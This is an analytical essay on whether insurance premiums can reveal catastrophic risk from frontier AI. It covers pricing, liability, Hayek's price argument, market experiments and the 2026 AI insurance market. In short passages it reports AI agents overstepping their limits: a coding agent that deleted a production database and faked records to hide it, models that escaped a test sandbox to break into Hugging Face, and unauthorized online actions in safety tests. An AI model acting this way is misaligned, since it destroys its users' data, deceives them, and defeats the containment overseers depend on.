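# Insurance prices as signals of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

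## The basics of insurance and catastrophic AI risk

Insurance is a contract in which one party pays a fixed price, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for a particular kind of loss if it happens. Marine insurance took its modern form in fourteenth-century Italy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers went on to cover factory machinery, electrical equipment, cars and nuclear power plants. Insurers have only recently begun to cover artificial intelligence. The hardest AI customers to insure are probably the frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

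Many experts worry that frontier AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, or that a model could escape its developer's control. Outsiders can hardly judge how likely this is, and the developer, which knows more, has a commercial reason to play down the risk. Some writers therefore look to insurance. If a developer had to buy cover for a disaster that its model caused, outsiders might be able to judge from the premium how dangerous the model is. An insurer that sets its price too low loses money, which is a reason to take its estimate seriously. Supporters of the idea also cite the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. But a premium also depends on factors other than danger, and a policy pays for only some of the harm that a disaster does.

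### What goes into a premium

Suppose that 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and that these losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss makes no other firm's loss more likely. Each firm's expected loss (the sum of each possible loss times its probability) is $10,000 a year, although in any given year it loses either nothing or $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them can expect about 100 claims a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between roughly 80 and 120. It can therefore charge each firm somewhat more than $10,000 and be fairly confident of having enough money to pay the claims. This is called pooling, and it works because the losses are independent and numerous.

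Trout and colleagues list the conditions that make a risk easy to insure. There should be many similar, independent policyholders. Losses should be accidental, and their time, place, amount and cause should be clear. The insurer should be able to calculate the chance of loss, and buyers should be able to afford the premium. Few risks meet every condition, and insurers differ in how far short a risk can fall before they refuse to cover it.

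Insurers add an amount called the loading to the expected loss. It covers staff and commissions, profit, a margin for error, and the cost of capital. An insurer needs capital to get through bad years, and regulators typically ask it to hold enough to survive a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years. For the 10,000 firms, that year would bring about 127 claims, so the insurer must have about $27 million available beyond the $100 million it expects to pay. The loading includes a return for whoever supplies that $27 million.

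For AI systems, Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Their product is the expected loss. The next two factors adjust for the system's safeguards and the industry that uses it, and the accumulation factor accounts for one fault that affects many customers at once. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so a real quote would be higher.

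Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year and makes a costly error once in 100,000 of them, at $50,000 an error. That is 20 errors and an expected loss of $1 million. If the safeguards are good (× 0.9), banking is a risky sector (× 1.2), the accumulation factor is 1.25 and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is about $1.5 million. If the insurer then becomes more worried about shared faults and raises the accumulation factor to 2, the premium rises to about $2.4 million, although the agent's error rate hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the two premiums could easily conclude that the agent had become more dangerous.

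Every policy also has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Many also have a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first. The premium covers only losses between the deductible and the limit, and a disaster can far exceed the limit. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $20 million a year, but an insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit can expect to pay only $50,000 of that. If the possible loss doubled to $40 billion, the insurer's expected payment would stay the same.

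A limit of $50 million matches the most that the reinsurer Munich Re offers in cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 carried by Hindustan Times. According to the same report, even a policy that covers far less than the potential loss is useful, because it shows that an outside party has assessed the risk and will take on some of it.

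Insurers check their prices afterwards using the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums earned. If each of the 10,000 firms paid $14,000, the loss ratio would be about 71% in an average year and about 86% in a year with 120 claims. Insurers that sell similar cover can have very different loss ratios. Among the twenty largest US cyber insurance groups, Trout and colleagues find a gap between the best-performing quarter of groups and the worst of 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Some of that gap comes from choosing and helping clients well, some from pricing, and presumably some from luck. For a disaster that might happen once in a century, decades of low loss ratios would be weak evidence that the price was right.

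Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to another company, either for a whole class of policies or for one large policy at a time. The insurer of the 10,000 firms might pay a reinsurer to cover the part of a year's claims above $120 million. The reinsurer's price becomes one of the insurer's costs, so the premiums policyholders pay reflect both companies' estimates of the risk.

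### Whose loss the policy covers

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses. It is meant for cases like that of the business whose coding agent, made by the software company Replit, deleted a production database after an instruction to freeze all changes and then faked about 4,000 records to hide it. Liability cover pays when the policyholder harms somebody else and that person has a legal claim. If a frontier model caused a disaster, most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, so liability cover matters most here.

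Liability insurance pays for harm only when the policyholder is legally liable for it. The standard US general liability policy, whose wording appears in Argo Group's *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), covers "those sums that the insured becomes legally obligated to pay as damages" for bodily injury or property damage. It also obliges the insurer to defend the policyholder in court. Insurance Journal (2016) advises readers to start with this clause, because a loss that falls outside it isn't covered, even if the policy's exclusions seem to imply otherwise. Other liability policies cover other kinds of damage, such as financial loss from faulty professional work.

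Before the insurer pays, someone has to sue or threaten to. The insured company has to be legally responsible for the harm, which often requires the victim to prove negligence. Then a court must award a sum, or the two sides must settle on one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of doing $100 million of harm, and victims would recover money in 40% of such cases, typically half of what they lost. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and the expected payment is $200,000. A new law that made developers pay in full without proof of fault would raise the expected payment fivefold, with no change in the model.

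Reducing liability can even increase the risk of harm. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases from cyber insurance in which insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may have lowered the legal risk, but if anything it raised the chance of another breach.

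Anthropic agreed to a settlement of $1.5 billion plus interest with authors who objected to the use of their books in training, and a court approved it in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The company's insurance did not cover the full amount, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the possibility that a larger disaster could bankrupt the developer and leave it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes.

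### Who buys the cover

Three kinds of company may want insurance against risks from the same model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models. Firms such as Cursor (programming tools), ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) and Harvey (legal work) build products on top of models. Businesses such as JP Morgan Chase and the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente use AI systems in their own operations. Trout and colleagues expect all three groups to need both first-party and liability cover.

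One AI accident can lead to claims against several companies and their insurers. Suppose a hospital runs a scheduling agent that a start-up built on a frontier developer's model, and the agent cancels urgent appointments. Patients sue the hospital. The hospital's insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from the start-up, whose insurer may in turn seek it from the developer. Each insurer's share of the loss depends on contracts and courts, and each insurer sets its premium using a different guess about that share.

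The hospital's premium would depend largely on how it uses the agent, including how many appointments the agent handles and whether a person checks the cancellations. It would be weak evidence of whether the underlying model could help a terrorist. The frontier developer's own premium would be more relevant, but there are too few frontier developers for pooling to work as well as it does for 10,000 firms. Hospitals, banks and law firms are numerous enough to pool, which is why most of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concerns them and the firms that supply them. Many of them don't yet have a separate price for AI risk, because most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in older policies that neither name nor exclude it.

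### Three sizes of loss

Insurers usually deal with routine claims. For example, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot invented. Losses like this are small and may become frequent, so insurers can learn from them. A wrongful-death suit over a chatbot is far more serious for everyone involved and could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, but insurers know how to handle sums of that size too.

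Insurers call an event a catastrophe when losses reach roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. A glossary from the US National Academies also stresses breadth, describing a danger to which a very large number of policyholders are subject. An AI example would be a failure at one model provider that halted work at thousands of businesses on the same day. The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, an IT failure that cost tens of billions of dollars. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could pay for catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though doing so would strain them.

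They call still larger risks societal-scale, and private markets can barely insure them. Their AI examples are bioterrorism with the help of a model and the loss of control over an advanced system. As a rule of thumb, they put the threshold at about $50 billion, so a $40 billion loss falls somewhere between the two categories. They estimate US losses at about $150 billion from the September 11 attacks and about $20 trillion from COVID-19, both in 2026 dollars. Trout's own article gives $16 trillion for the pandemic, but insurers could not pay either amount. Nobody can insure against human extinction, the worst outcome that some experts fear.

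People who write about AI policy often use "catastrophic risk" to mean societal-scale losses, whereas an insurer may use the same phrase for a bad hurricane. An accurate premium for catastrophic AI risk in the insurer's sense could still leave out the scenarios that worry AI researchers most.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the registration statement for its stock-market listing in October 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Capacity means the total that insurers can promise to pay while staying solvent. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* adds that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilizational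 scale. It says policies might well cover other severe events, such as a cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier or a robot that injures workers.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about the lower end. They believe businesses could buy explicit AI cover with combined limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, which is a reason for some caution about the date. Even if the forecast is right, it applies far more to companies that build on or use AI models than to the few that train them.

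### Moral hazard, adverse selection and accumulation risk

Moral hazard is a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a developer that is well insured against the theft of its model might spend less on guarding it.

Adverse selection is the tendency of companies that know they are riskier than average to buy more insurance when the price is based on average risk. More careful companies find that price too high and may go without insurance, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers than it planned for.

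Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. If the 10,000 firms in the pooling example all relied on one model, and a flaw in it had a 1% chance per year of hitting all of them, the expected loss would still be $100 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw struck.

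## Hayek's argument applied to insurance premiums

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning and never mentions insurance. Hayek asks how a society can make good use of knowledge that no single person has. A planner who knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences could run an economy by calculation. In reality, this knowledge is split among millions of people, and the pieces are often incomplete and contradictory.

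Hayek separates scientific knowledge, or knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He grants that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Knowledge of circumstances belongs to people like the shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty, or the factory manager who knows which machine is idle. A central office can't gather this knowledge through statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concludes that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions.

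People who make decisions using local knowledge still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thinks they can learn enough from prices. Suppose, in his example, that somebody finds a new use for tin, or that one source of supply disappears. A few people know this directly and act on it, and the price rises. Users of tin everywhere economise, which raises demand for its substitutes, and then for the substitutes of those substitutes. Most of these people never learn what happened. They don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell, since they should use less tin in either case.

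The price of tin reflects how scarce tin has become, but not why. Hayek claims only that people adjust in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly. He adds that prices convey scarcity less well when they are rigid, though other contract terms may then change instead.

### Five premises

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that investors should be able to buy bonds that lose their value in an AI disaster. Investors would assess each developer's risk for themselves, and safer developers would pay less. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

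The same hope for insurance premiums depends on five premises:

1. A price for the risk exists. The policies that insurers sell and the exclusions they write show how far this is true. According to AI Frontiers, the market can't currently provide liability insurance for extreme AI catastrophes.
2. The price moves mainly with expected loss. The relevant evidence is how insurers set premiums without a history of claims, and what they charge after a disaster has used up their capital.
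3. People who know about hazards can bring their knowledge to the price, and want to. Experiments on markets bear on this, and so does the experience of cyber insurers.
4. The losses that matter fall on parties to the contract. Liability law, policy limits and bankruptcy determine how much of a disaster the developer and its insurer would pay for.
5. Developers respond to the price. The evidence here concerns whether insured companies take more care, and how large a premium is beside the profit from releasing a model early.

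The hope that premiums will make developers safer depends on all five premises, but a regulator who just wants to use a premium as an estimate of danger needs only the first four.

### Scarcity and probability

Suppose a severe hurricane season leaves reinsurers short of capital, and premiums for AI cover double. A developer that responds by taking fewer risks is behaving sensibly, much like the tin user in Hayek's example, because the capital backing its policy has become scarcer. But a regulator who concludes that AI models have become twice as dangerous is wrong. Hayek admired prices for letting people act without knowing why a price changed, but anyone using a premium to measure danger needs to know why it changed.

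Pricing catastrophic AI risk also requires a different kind of knowledge from pricing tin. The owner of a tin mine knows that the mine has flooded, and a manufacturer knows how much tin it wants. The chance that a frontier model helps someone start an epidemic depends partly on similar facts. A security engineer may know that too many employees can copy the model, and a tester may know that the company cut its last round of tests short. But someone also has to judge how much each fact adds to the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and nobody learns that by doing their job. This judgment is closer to the scientific knowledge on which Hayek was willing to defer to experts. If the experts share a mistaken theory of how models fail, a market among them will probably produce a price that reflects the same mistake.

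Mistakes about rare events also last longer. A dealer who overestimates the demand for tin soon finds out, because the tin goes unsold. But suppose one insurer puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 99% if the first insurer is right and about 90% if the second is. A decade without a disaster is therefore very little evidence for either estimate over the other, and in the meantime the first insurer has probably won most of the business by charging less.

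Hayek's argument gives good reason to expect that people inside AI companies know useful things that no regulator has collected, but much weaker reason to expect that a price will turn that knowledge into an accurate probability.

### Many traders or a few underwriters

Anyone who thinks tin is mispriced can buy or sell it, but an academic who thinks an insurance premium is far too low has no way to bet against it. To get a quote, a broker sends the developer's application to a few underwriters, who decide for insurance companies which risks to accept and at what price. Each underwriter offers terms or declines, and the policy then typically runs for a year.

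Suppose three insurers estimate the expected claims on a developer's policy at $2 million, $5 million and $20 million. If one insurer can take on the whole policy, the developer will buy it from the most optimistic of them, and the premium won't reflect the $20 million estimate. The problem is smaller for a large policy that several insurers must share, because the price has to be high enough to attract the last insurer needed. But one lead insurer often negotiates the terms and the others follow them, so five insurers on a policy may have made only one careful assessment between them.

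Hayek's remark about rigid prices applies well to insurance, because a worried underwriter can reduce cover in ways that premiums alone don't show. The underwriter can keep the premium at $1 million and cut the limit from $50 million to $25 million, which doubles the price of each dollar of cover. The underwriter can also exclude AI losses altogether, and Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to do so.

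### Laboratory markets

Economists have trouble testing whether real prices reflect everything traders know, because they don't know what the traders know. In a laboratory, they can hand out the information themselves. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) reports a famous set of such experiments. An earlier version from 1983 describes eleven markets, each with eight or twelve student traders.

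The students traded certificates that paid a dividend at the end of each period. The dividend depended on which of three states (x, y or z) applied in that period. Traders weren't told the state, only one of the two states that it wasn't. If the state was x, half of the traders learned that it wasn't y and the other half learned that it wasn't z, so together they had enough information to work out the state.

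Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how the price could reveal it. In their example a certificate pays 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency, with equal probability. Suppose that the true value is 50:

- Traders who have ruled out 240 think that the certificate is worth 50 or 490, so they value it at 270 on average.
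- Traders who have ruled out 490 value it at 145.
- If any traders had ruled out 50, they would value it at 365 and bid more than 270.
- Nobody bids between 270 and 365, so an attentive trader can infer that nobody has ruled out 50. That means the value must be 50, and the price should fall to 50.

If the traders used only their own clues, the price would settle near 270 instead.

Plott and Sunder found that whether prices reflected traders' pooled information depended on how they set up the market. Prices failed to reflect it when a single certificate paid different dividends to different traders. They did reflect it in two markets with a separate certificate for each state, which paid only if that state occurred, and in three markets where one certificate paid all traders the same dividends. Plott and Sunder suspect that the last two arrangements made it easier for traders to work out why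 others were buying or selling.

The original experiment had only five markets. Corgnet and colleagues ran each of them four more times, with 144 students and a preregistered plan, and mostly failed to get the same result. In one period, for example, the state was x, and a certificate for x was worth 230 francs to the traders who valued it most. Its average price was 215 francs in the original experiment but 98 in the replication.

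*When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, tested markets that combined the two features that had seemed to help, a separate certificate for each state and the same payoff for every trader. These markets reliably reflected the pooled information. Many prediction markets work this way, the paper notes, but insurance policies mostly don't. A single premium may cover a stolen model, bad advice from a chatbot and a catastrophe, so an insurer that sees a rival quote a high price can't easily tell which of these the rival is worried about.

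It also matters how many people have each piece of information. In the experiments reported in *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2011), eight people traded a certificate that would pay either a dollar or nothing. Before each of the last eight trading periods, the experimenters drew a chip from an urn and put it back. Two-thirds of the chips were red if the certificate would pay a dollar, and two-thirds were black if it would pay nothing. If red had been drawn three more times than black, the chance that the certificate would pay a dollar was 8 in 9.

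When only one or two of the eight traders saw each chip, the price didn't follow the chips. It settled early at a level that differed from one group to the next. The price responded only when four traders saw each chip, and even then only partly. This suggests that a premium may not reflect a fault that only one engineer knows about. The laboratory traders also had an easier task in other ways, since they knew every possible value of the certificate and found out the true one the same day.

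### Orange juice and the Challenger accident

Real markets have sometimes done better. Nearly all the oranges for US frozen juice used to come from central Florida, where a freeze could ruin the crop. The price of orange juice futures (contracts to buy juice at a later date) should therefore rise when traders expect cold weather. A 1984 study by the finance professor Richard Roll, quoted by Economics Network, found a "statistically significant relation" between changes in this price and later errors in the official temperature forecasts, so the price contained some information about the weather that the official forecasts lacked.

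But *Big Data Climate Commodity Production Forecasts* reports that Roll also found weather explained only a small part of the movement in juice prices. It adds that Boudoukh and colleagues revisited the question in 2007 and could explain about half of the movement with freezing temperatures. Even on the higher estimate, someone who inferred the temperature from the price would often be wrong. Orange juice traders also see freezes repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right about each one, which gives them practice that nobody gets with AI catastrophes.

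The space shuttle Challenger exploded on January 28, 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied the shares of the four main companies that worked on the shuttle. Within 13 minutes of the explosion, so many people wanted to sell shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them. The shares ended the day down almost 12%, while those of the other three companies lost between 2% and 3.3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters had caused the accident.

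Morton Thiokol did more of its business with NASA than the other three companies did, so its shares might have fallen furthest anyway. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would account for a fall of only about 4.5%. The company's market value dropped by about $200 million, which is close to the total they later calculated for settlements, a forfeited payment from NASA, and lost profits on repair work and a lost contract. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose which costs to count after the fact. They also couldn't identify the traders who brought the information to the market. A second study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also finds that the market singled out Morton Thiokol, but gives the timing as "within days".

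Maloney and Mulherin find no unusual movement in Morton Thiokol's shares before the explosion, although NASA and the company had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year. On the morning of the launch, engineers at the company had even recommended a delay because of the cold. For AI we mainly need the warning, since after a catastrophe we would presumably learn which developer was responsible without looking at its premium.

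A share price is a poor instrument for this purpose. Suppose investors had known about the seals and thought there was a 1% chance of a crash. A 1% chance of a 12% fall should lower the price by 0.12%, which would be hard to notice because Morton Thiokol's shares routinely moved by nearly 2% in a day. An insurance policy that covered only shuttle accidents would have been much more sensitive, provided that somebody told the insurer about the seals. If the insurer had then raised its estimate of the chance of a crash from 0.5% to 1%, its expected loss would have doubled.

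### Who pays to find out?

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that a price can't go on fully reflecting information that costs money to collect. If it did, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn the result from the price for free. But if nobody did the research, the price couldn't reflect it, and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz resolved this paradox by noting that prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as when people sell because they need cash. These movements partly hide what the researchers know, which lets the researchers earn enough to cover their costs.

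Insurers have the same problem, because an insurer's price can reveal its research to rivals. Suppose that a developer's expected claims are either $4 million or $16 million a year and that insurers think the two equally likely. Ignoring expenses and profit, they all quote the average, $10 million. One insurer then spends $1 million on tests, learns that expected claims are $4 million, and offers a policy for $9 million. If its rivals see the offer and know about the tests, they can guess the result and offer $5 million. Competition then pushes the price towards $4 million, and the insurer that ran the tests never recovers its $1 million. An insurer that expects this won't run the tests.

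An insurer that pays for testing could protect itself by keeping its quote secret, but then outsiders can't learn anything from the premium. Insurers could also share the cost of testing. Trout and colleagues describe parts of the infrastructure for AI insurance as public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they helped pay, and they call for the industry to build it together. Experiments suggest that the problem is real. Corgnet and colleagues cite three in which traders could buy information, and all three found that prices were wrong.

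### Who would take the other side?

Another obstacle is the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982. It assumes that people have already divided their risks among themselves as well as they can, so new information is the only reason left to trade. It also assumes that they start with the same beliefs and reason correctly, and that all of this is common knowledge among them. If one of them then learns something and offers a trade, one side can expect to gain only if the other loses. The person who receives the offer can infer from it that accepting is probably a mistake, and so refuses. For example, if an engineer offers to bet you $1,000 that her employer's model will cause an accident this year, you have reason to refuse because she may know more about the model than you do.

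The offer may still change your mind about the model, so it can reveal information even if no trade happens. The theorem also doesn't rule out insurance, because a developer has other reasons to buy it. The developer may prefer a certain cost of $3 million to a small chance of losing $100 million, or its customers may insist on cover. The theorem is more of a problem for an engineer or academic who has no risk of their own to insure and wants to trade purely on what they know.

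People do accept bets that the theorem implies they should refuse. In Shachat and Srinivasan's experiments, traders who had seen no chip kept trading. Informed traders could therefore profit from them, as Grossman and Stiglitz's solution requires, but could also trade on what they knew without moving the price.

### Two developers and one engineer

Suppose two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, look the same from outside, with the same revenue and test results. Each wants a liability policy with a limit of $100 million. Insurers estimate that each has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount, so the expected payment is $1 million, and the premium with loading is $3 million. But an engineer at Birch has noticed that its system for blocking dangerous requests stops working under heavy traffic. Birch's true chance of a claim is 3%, and its premium would be $9 million with proportional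 loading. How could the premium come to reflect what she knows?

She would probably start by telling her manager. If Birch fixes the fault before it renews its policy, the premium should stay at $3 million. That's the best outcome for everyone, but the premium won't reflect what she found. If Birch tells its insurer about the fault without fixing it, it may pay an extra $6 million a year. If it says nothing, it saves the $6 million, although the insurer may be able to refuse a later claim because Birch hid something important. Managers who foresee this may prefer not to have her warning in writing.

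The insurer might find the fault on its own. It could test the system, but it would have to think of testing it under heavy traffic. It could interview Birch's staff, but it would have to pick the right engineer and ask the right question. That engineer could also call the insurer, but she would probably be breaking a confidentiality agreement and would get nothing for it, and the insurer would have trouble checking her story without Birch's help.

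She could instead go to a regulator or a newspaper. If the story became public, the premium might well jump to $9 million. But by then everyone would know about the fault, and the premium would add only an estimate of how serious it was.

If Birch's shares trade publicly, the engineer could also bet on a fall in their price, and an underwriter might notice the movement. Insider-trading law generally forbids such a bet, and one engineer's savings wouldn't move a large company's share price much. As with Morton Thiokol, even a correct adjustment for a small chance of disaster could be too small to see. A prediction market on AI accidents would isolate the risk better, but she would still need people willing to bet against her.

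Her knowledge might also affect how much insurance Birch requests. If managers know about the fault, they may ask for a limit of $300 million, and an underwriter may wonder why. But Alder could ask for the same limit because a big customer demands it, so the request is only weak evidence of a fault.

She could also go to work for an insurer or an auditor. There she could make sure every developer had to test its safeguards under heavy traffic, without revealing anything about Birch. I suspect this is one of the more realistic routes, but it takes years and depends on people moving between the two industries.

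Finally, the safeguard could fail in a minor way first. Somebody makes a small claim, the insurer investigates, and Birch's premium goes up at the next renewal. Insurers learn about most ordinary risks this way, but it works for catastrophes only if a small failure happens to come before the large one.

When a tin mine floods, it ships less tin, and the price rises whether or not the foreman tells anyone why. An engineer at a frontier AI developer, however, can do her job well without changing anything an insurer can see.

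## AI cover on sale and excluded in 2026

In 2026 a company can buy insurance against a chatbot giving its customers wrong answers, but a frontier developer apparently can't buy billions of dollars of liability cover at any price. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times that the biggest developers could afford such cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The first premise, that a price for the risk exists, therefore holds for some AI risks but mostly fails for catastrophic ones.

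### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover expressly insures AI losses. The oldest such product is aiSure, which Munich Re has sold since 2018. Munich Re and the buyer agree on a target for a particular model, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 AI products and add-ons to older policies. The table shows six of them. Most of the details come from that catalogue and from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

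| Seller | On sale since | What the cover pays for | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | A model that misses an agreed performance target | $50 million |
| AXA XL | 2024 | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU AI Act | – |
| Armilla | 2025 | False or inaccurate output, underperformance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
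| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | 2025 | Failures of AI agents, including false output, infringement and data leaks | $50 million |
| Coalition | 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake | – |
| Testudo | 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are agencies that design policies and choose customers, while insurers, mostly in the Lloyd's of London market, pay the claims. Agencies like these typically earn commission. This weakens one reason for trusting a premium, because the agencies set the price but the insurers lose most if it's too low.

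The catalogue gives launch dates and some coverage limits, but no premiums. Insurers quote prices privately to each applicant and their broker, so regulators and journalists can't learn from them. According to Leung and colleagues, none of the AI products has a published claims history either.

The cover on sale also doesn't match the harms people report. A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compares the products with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the records contain no case of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may go unreported, but insurers also seem to have started with risks they could measure and write into a contract.

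Some policies are narrower than their names suggest. According to Bloomberg Law, one type covers only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and another excludes "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. The black-box exclusion, if read strictly, could apply to every frontier model.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Insurers call older policies that neither name nor exclude AI "silent cover". Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that these policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risk. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient, an ordinary liability policy may well pay. But the hospital's premium is a poor guide to AI risk, because its insurer probably never estimated that risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

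Insurers are now preparing to remove this silent cover. Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lawyers read that phrase broadly. National Law Review explains that an insurer only has to show that the AI and the harm were closely enough connected, even if AI wasn't the only cause.

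Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were already in force. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number filed, apparently confusing the two figures. Both figures are counts of records, not insurers, and a company that files one form in 30 states presumably creates 30 records. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

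A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer may never use it. American International Group (AIG) described generative AI in its filing as a "wide-ranging technology" and said claims would "likely increase over time", but it says it has no current plans to use the exclusion. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The filing is therefore very weak evidence of what AIG thinks about the risk.

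W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover if a plaintiff merely claims that AI played a part. Leung and colleagues judge that it excludes 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. Great American has also filed an exclusion, which they group with filings by AIG and several others. The public summaries of these filings support a firm judgment on only three threats.

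Two attempts to map the whole market reach very different results. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a grid of 14 AI risks against eight ordinary types of business insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues compare their 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions, and find a public position on 461 combinations, of which 53% are affirmative cover. Much of the difference arises because the second study includes policies designed for AI. It also counts a risk as covered if the seller's marketing names it, so Leung and colleagues call their figure an upper bound. The Geneva Association's grid may overstate exclusions, because many of them are probably losses that the policy would never have covered, with or without AI.

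Brokers have started to oppose AI exclusions. In October 2026 the head of Marsh's brokerage business told leading insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step", and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

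CSIS describes the insurance market's reaction as "once again exclusion". Its main evidence is that ISO confirmed it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI (systems that act on their own). But ISO confirmed this on July 10, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged its models were responsible. The exclusions can't have been a response to either disclosure. In October, Verisk was still only considering them.

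The incidents did expose a problem with existing cyber policies, many of which depend on what a "user" did. If that word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent. Insurers were already having trouble judging the newest models before the summer. In June the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted access and outdated public tests left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

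If underwriters did raise their quotes for OpenAI in July, outsiders couldn't see it, as they could see the fall in Morton Thiokol's shares.

### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurers often judge whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they happen at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they happen, and whether the buyer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are adequate and whether cover limits are acceptable. The last two are whether the cover is legal and whether it fits public policy.

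In October 2025, the Geneva Association judged that generative AI violates three of the criteria, strains five and satisfies one. Two of the violated criteria concern the size of the worst possible loss and the buyer knowing more than the insurer. CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

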